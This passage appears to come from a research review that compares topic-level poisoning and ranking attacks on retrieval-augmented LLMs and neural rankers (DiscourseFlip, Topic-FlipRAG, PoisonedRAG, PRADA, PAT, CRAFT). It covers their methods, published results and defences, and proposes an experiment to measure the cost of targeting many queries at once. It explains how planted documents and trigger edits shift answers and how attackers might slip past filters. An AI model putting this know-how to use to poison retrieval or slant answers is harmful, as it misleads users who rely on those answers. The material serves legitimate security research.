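| *Topic-FlipRAG* | 22.7% → 18.4% | 10.2% → 6.4% | 35.9% → 25.0% | 16.7% → 15.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 12.3% → 8.7% | 5.9% → 3.9% | 20.3% → 16.8% | 11.1% → 8.1% |
| UniC-RAG | 8.8% → 3.5% | 4.3% → 1.8% | 16.4% → 6.8% | 7.3% → 5.7% |

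Paraphrasing reduces the effect of *Topic-FlipRAG* on the answers by more than a third, so Wu and Saxena overstate the result when they list paraphrasing among the defences that this attack evades. Paraphrasing reduces the effect of *DiscourseFlip* by about a quarter. GRADA cuts the RASR of *DiscourseFlip* by a third, the largest cut among the defences with published figures, but planted documents still reach the model for 41% of the queries. An attacker who plants ten documents on neighbouring subjects may supply the related text that GRADA counts in a document's favour.

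### Making the answers neutral

Two further defences in *DiscourseFlip* act on opinions directly. In the first, a language model rewrites every retrieved passage in neutral wording before the answering model reads it. This made UniC-RAG almost completely ineffective, because its documents carry instructions to the model and the rewriting removes them. The other attacks lost little effectiveness, because neutral wording removes loaded adjectives but doesn't change the selection of facts, which carries the slant.

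The other is a safeguard for sensitive topics, modelled on the rules that search companies and AI developers publish. It tells the model to stay neutral on any question about the protected topic. Most attacks lost more than half of their effect, but *DiscourseFlip* kept about 60% of its coverage and 45% of its ASV, because many of its queries are not closely enough related to the protected topic to trigger the rule.

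A single instruction removed more than half of the stance shift from an attack designed to get round it, although Gong and colleagues present this result as a failure of the safeguard. An operator could also protect more than the root topic, since they built their network using a language model and Wikipedia entries, which a defender can use as easily as an attacker. The system would then give bland answers on a hundred or more subjects for each sensitive topic, including many where people want a judgement, such as a company's share price.

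They left out defences that take a majority vote among the retrieved passages, arguing that voting would amplify a one-sided set. They also tested each defence separately, so the effect of combining paraphrasing, GRADA and a safeguard is unknown. Since these act at different points, their effects might well add up.

Wu and Saxena criticise *Topic-FlipRAG* for offering no working defence and propose one, called BiasDef. For each question, the defender collects passages with a range of opinions, turns them into vectors, and finds the direction along which the vectors differ most. Since the passages share a subject and differ in stance, that direction should run from one side of the debate to the other. A passage's position along that direction is its polarisation score. On 350 passages about 50 questions, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with GPT-5.2's ratings. BiasDef drops retrieved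 passages whose scores skew the set, and Wu and Saxena report that it reduces bias in the answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6.

The attack designed alongside the filter chooses passages for their extreme scores, which makes them good targets for filtering. Passages that lean only moderately, planted in larger numbers, would be harder to remove. The filter also scores what a passage argues regardless of its source, so it may discard an honest article with a strong opinion. Each question needs its own set of passages, so protecting a network like those in *DiscourseFlip* would mean building about 146 sets for every root topic.

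## How topic attacks compare with single-query attacks

An attacker with one page and 20 target queries can tune the page to one query or try to raise its ranking for all 20. Targeting all 20 should make the page weaker on any one query, but it gives the page 20 chances to appear in the results.

### The cost of sharing one edit

Let g(q, e) be the number of places a document gains for query q after edit e. Suppose the attacker faces the same limits on edits whether the target is one query or a group of n. Then

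max over e of (1/n) Σ g(q, e) ≤ (1/n) Σ [max over e of g(q, e)].

The left side is the best average gain from one edit shared by the whole group. The right side is the average gain when the attacker can use a different edit for each query. The inequality holds because, on each query, a shared edit can do no better than the best edit for that query.

Suppose the group has two queries and the limits allow three edits.

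| Edit | Gain for query 1 | Gain for query 2 | Average gain | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 80 | 45 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An attacker who can choose a different edit for each query uses A for query 1 and B for query 2, and gains 80 places on each. An attacker who must use the same edit for both gains at most 45 places on average, which is 35 fewer. An attacker who cares most about the query with the smaller gain would pick C, which lowers the average by another five places. All three edits raise the document for both queries, so QSR@100 does not reflect the loss from sharing an edit.

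The attacker needs two versions of the page to gain 80 places on both queries. The shoe seller has only one, and making both edits to it could exceed the limit on changes.

For a dense retriever, the ceiling formula gives a topic attack's disadvantage in similarity instead of ranking places. For groups like those in *Topic-FlipRAG*'s MS MARCO test, the disadvantage is 1 minus the ceiling of 0.72, or about 0.28. There is no such formula for a neural ranker, so researchers have to measure the disadvantage by experiment.

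The inequality compares the best possible edits, which a real attack may not find. A good search for a shared edit could therefore do better on every query than a poor search for single-query edits.

### How the single-query attacks work

PRADA, an attack by Wu and colleagues, replaces words with synonyms. It uses the gradients of a surrogate ranker to pick the words that most affect a page's rank, up to 50 in a document or 20 in a short passage. It shifts each word's vector in the direction that should raise the page, then looks for a synonym close to the shifted vector. After each replacement, it submits the page to the real ranker and keeps the replacement only if the page has risen.

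These trials matter more than the gradients. With random shifts instead of gradients, PRADA's success rate on documents fell only from 96.7% to 94.7%. When Wu and colleagues removed both the trials and the synonym rule, the success rate fell to 39.6%. PRADA also rejects most of its replacements. It altered 4.0% of the text, about 15 words, while baselines that changed all 50 words altered 13.0%. With a group of queries, a replacement may raise the page for some and lower it for others, so testing each word this way becomes much less useful.

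PAT, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Order-Disorder*, adds a six-word trigger to the start of a passage. It joins the three top-ranked passages into one text, then looks for words that make the target passage score higher than that text on the surrogate model. It builds the trigger one word at a time, keeping the ten best partial triggers at each step and favouring words that read naturally. Unlike PRADA, PAT doesn't test its words on the real ranker.

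*Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* combines PRADA and PAT with a method for replacing phrases. One network marks weak spots in the document, and another picks from the edits the three methods propose until 25 words have changed.

CRAFT, the attack in *Led to Mislead*, has a language model write a sentence to insert into the passage. The researchers trained the model on sentences that had raised passages in the target ranker. In their procedure, the ranker scores every new version of a passage and the attack keeps the best one, although they state that the trained model needs no further access to the ranker. CRAFT therefore benefits from trials that PAT doesn't have.

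### What the published results can and can't show

| Attack | Tested by | Ranker and text | Starting ranks | Size of edit | Documents that rose | Average boost | Top-ten rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Wu and colleagues | BERT, documents | 11–100 | Up to 50 words | 96.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| PAT | Liu and colleagues | MiniLM, passages | Last 5 of 1,000 | 6 words | 92.2% | 373 | Not reported |
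| Multi-granular attack | Multi-granular study | BERT, documents | Last 5 of 100 | Up to 25 words | 98.9% | 88.1 | 36.9% |
| PRADA | Multi-granular study | BERT, documents | Last 5 of 100 | Up to 25 words | 78.9% | 55.9 | 9.6% |
| PAT | Multi-granular study | BERT, documents | Last 5 of 100 | Up to 25 words | 82.3% | 60.3 | 18.3% |
| CRAFT | *Led to Mislead* | MiniLM, passages | 996–1,000 | About 20 tokens | 100% | 940.5 | 22.2% |
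| PRADA | *Led to Mislead* | MiniLM, passages | 996–1,000 | About 18 tokens | 74.3% | 75.5 | 0.0% |
| PAT | *Led to Mislead* | MiniLM, passages | 996–1,000 | About 6 tokens | 80.1% | 79.6 | 0.1% |

Only results from the same study are directly comparable, partly because the starting rank makes a large difference. The multi-granular attack brought 90.2% of documents into the top ten when they started between ranks 30 and 60, but only 36.9% when they started at the bottom. PRADA's success rate was 84.5% for documents at ranks 11 to 20 and 87.5% for those at ranks 91 to 100. Its average over all nine bands was 96.7%, so it must have succeeded almost every time in the seven bands between. RELEVANT's topic test used only documents near the bottom, one of the two hardest starting positions for PRADA.

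An attack's success also depends on the queries and the ranker. CRAFT brought 22.2% of the lowest-ranked passages into the top ten for one set of MS MARCO queries, but 56.9% for the queries from a 2019 TREC contest. Of the passages that started between ranks 51 and 100, it brought 44.5% into the top ten against MiniLM and 19.0% against a ranker built on a large language model.

Results differ even when the tests are almost identical. *Order-Disorder* and *Led to Mislead* both tested PAT on the 2019 TREC queries against the same public MiniLM ranker, using triggers of about six words and passages from the bottom of a list of 1,000. *Order-Disorder* reports an average boost of 373 places, with 10.2% of passages reaching the top 50, while *Led to Mislead* reports 110 places and 0.5%. *Order-Disorder* used a random half of the 200 queries and *Led to Mislead* used all of them, but that seems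 unlikely to explain a threefold difference in average boost. The surrogates may also have differed.

Comparisons across papers can therefore give very different answers, depending on which papers are used. PAT's 373 places are 37% of a list of 1,000, and the 36.7 places that RELEVANT's trigger gained for groups of 20 queries are 37% of a list of 100. By that comparison, sharing a trigger across queries seems not to weaken the attack. If the 110 places from *Led to Mislead* were used instead of PAT's 373, the topic attack would look more than three times as strong as the single-query one.

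The multi-granular study allows a better comparison because its set-up is close to that of RELEVANT's test. Both used MS MARCO documents near the bottom of a list of 100, and their BERT rankers had almost the same MRR@10 (38.5 and 38.6). With 25 replaced words, PRADA gained 55.9 places for one query. In the topic test, with up to 50 words, the adapted PRADA gained 16.9 places and RELEVANT's substitutions gained 27.8. The topic attacks could change twice as many words but gained half as much or less, which suggests that the gain is much smaller when the same changes must work for a group of queries.

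Term spamming shows the same pattern. Overwriting part of the document with 25 words from a single query gained 68.2 places, more than PRADA or PAT, while using words from all 20 queries gained 18.6. Spamming involves no search that could fail, so the gain probably fell because one stretch of text can hold only a little for each of 20 queries. But the spammer drew the words at random, and choosing them carefully would make the drop smaller.

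These gaps of 28 to 50 places are the best available estimates for neural rankers, but they are rough. The two tests used different queries, and a document that ranks near the bottom for one query is a different kind of target from one that ranks near the bottom on average across 20 queries. No similar estimate is possible for triggers, because the single-query test allowed 25 words and the topic test allowed only five.

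### Why beating the baselines doesn't measure the cost

Papers on topic attacks include single-query methods but run them on the whole group, as in the tests of RELEVANT against PAT and PRADA. This shows which method finds the better shared edit. In the example with edits A, B and C, suppose an adapted single-query method finds C and a topic attack finds A. The topic attack does better by an average of five places, but the loss from sharing one edit is still 35.

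*DiscourseFlip* took its baselines further from their original purpose. Gong and colleagues gave PoisonedRAG ten documents per network, all starting with the root topic's query. With the BGE retriever and support as the target, at least one of them reached the top five for 8.8% of the queries, compared with 44.5% for *DiscourseFlip*. The gap is unsurprising, because the copied query matches only one query in the network. The test shows that *DiscourseFlip* is more effective with ten documents per network, but not how it would compare with PoisonedRAG if the attacker planted separate documents for every query.

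Wang and colleagues' comparison of local and global attacks is the closest published measurement of how much effectiveness an attack loses when it targets many queries instead of one. Their global words had to work across unrelated subjects, so an attack on a single topic could lose much less.

### Documents per query reached

The argument for topic attacks is that they need fewer planted documents to affect the same number of queries. Gong and colleagues compare attacks on RAG systems by the number of planted documents needed to affect 100 target queries. The right-hand column shows the calculation that matches each figure.

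| Attack | Documents per 100 queries | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 500 | 5 for each query |
| FlippedRAG | 500 | 5 for each query |
| GARAG and RIPRAG, also single-query attacks | 100 | 1 for each query |
| *Topic-FlipRAG* | 23.8 | 5 for 21 queries |
| UniC-RAG | 20 | 100 for 500 queries |
| *DiscourseFlip* | 6.8 | 10 for 146 queries |

By these figures, *DiscourseFlip* is 73 times as efficient as PoisonedRAG. But the figures count the queries each attack targets, not the answers it changes, and they depend on the budget chosen for each attack. They also don't account for differences between the attacks, such as PoisonedRAG targeting factual questions and UniC-RAG needing white-box access to the retriever.

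The order also depends on the test. In its MS MARCO test, *Topic-FlipRAG* used one document for an average of 22.28 queries, or 4.5 documents per 100 queries, fewer than *DiscourseFlip*. RELEVANT used one document for 20 queries, or 5 per 100.

*DiscourseFlip* allows a fairer count because every attack in its main test had ten documents and the same queries. The number of documents per 100 answers moved is then 6.85 divided by the coverage. The table shows this number for the BGE retriever, with Llama 3.1 writing the answers.

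| Attack | Supporting: coverage | Documents per 100 answers moved | Opposing: coverage | Documents per 100 answers moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiscourseFlip* | 27.1% | 25 | 32.5% | 21 |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 8.5% | 80 | 14.6% | 47 |

The advantage of *DiscourseFlip* shrinks from a factor of 73 to 3.2 when it promotes support and 2.2 when it promotes opposition. Subtracting about 4.5 points of coverage for noise raises these factors to about 5.6 and 2.8. A stronger retriever also makes the attack less efficient. With Qwen3-Embedding and support as the target, it needs about 57 documents per 100 answers moved.

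The multi-granular attack brought 36.9% of bottom-ranked pages into the top ten for their one query, so 100 edited pages would produce about 37 appearances on the first page of results. RELEVANT's trigger had a top-ten rate of 6.5% for groups of 20 queries, so 100 pages would produce at least 130 appearances. The topic attack added five words per page, while the single-query attack could change 25. The count for the single-query attack is probably too low, however, because a page edited for one query may also rise for related ones.

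A top-ten appearance is also worth more for a query that people search more often. A single-query attacker will naturally choose the most common query. If that query accounts for a share w of all searches on the topic, the edited page appears in the top ten for about 0.369w of the searches. The page with RELEVANT's trigger appears for about 6.5% of them, if its chances are the same for every query. The single-query attack therefore reaches more searchers when w is above about 18%. A topic attack would work better for a seller whose customers use 20 phrases about equally often, but not for one whose customers mostly type "running shoes".

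### An experiment that would settle it

To measure the cost of sharing, researchers would need to run both kinds of attack on the same documents and queries, with the same ranker, the same surrogate and the same limits on edits. For each target document and its group of 20 queries, they would make 20 single-query edits and one shared edit, and score all 21 on every query. This gives three results:

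- the own-query gain, from scoring each single-query edit on the query it was made for;
- the shared gain, from scoring the shared edit on the whole group;
- the carried-over gain, from scoring each single-query edit on the other 19 queries.

The own-query gain minus the shared gain is how much gain an attacker gives up by using one edit for the whole group. The carried-over gain is how much an ordinary single-query edit also helps on the group's other queries. In the example, edit A has an own-query gain of 80 and a carried-over gain of 10, so it averages 45 over the group. The best shared edit has the same average, so an attacker who cared only about the average would have no reason to use a topic attack.

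No published test of a neural ranker seems to report the carried-over gain. The student contests under BERT suggest it could be small, but a trigger made from a topic's main keywords might carry over well and could also be close to the best shared edit.

The shared and single-query edits should come from the same search method, so that differences in search quality don't distort the measured loss from sharing one edit. RELEVANT could produce both, because it becomes a single-query attack when the group contains one query. Running it on groups of one, two, five, ten and 20 queries would also show how quickly the loss grows. If the search misses good edits, the shared edit may appear to beat the single-query ones. Researchers can prevent this by pooling all 21 edits, then comparing the best edit for each query with the best one for the whole group. The measured gains will then always obey the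 inequality.

With 20 groups and ten documents per group, the experiment needs only 4,000 single-query edits, 200 shared edits and 84,000 relevance scores from the target ranker. Repeating it with limits of five, ten and 25 words would show whether longer edits narrow the gap between shared and single-query edits, as they should if the gap exists because a short edit lacks room for every query. Because PAT's published results differ so much between laboratories, at least one of the single-query attacks should be an existing method with code that others can run.

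Researchers comparing the two attacks should report the average boost and the top-ten rate, both with and without weighting queries by how often people search for them, along with the gain on the worst query. They should also score every edit on held-out queries from the same topic, because an edit made for the whole topic may do worse than a single-query edit on the latter's target query but better on queries the attacker didn't plan for.
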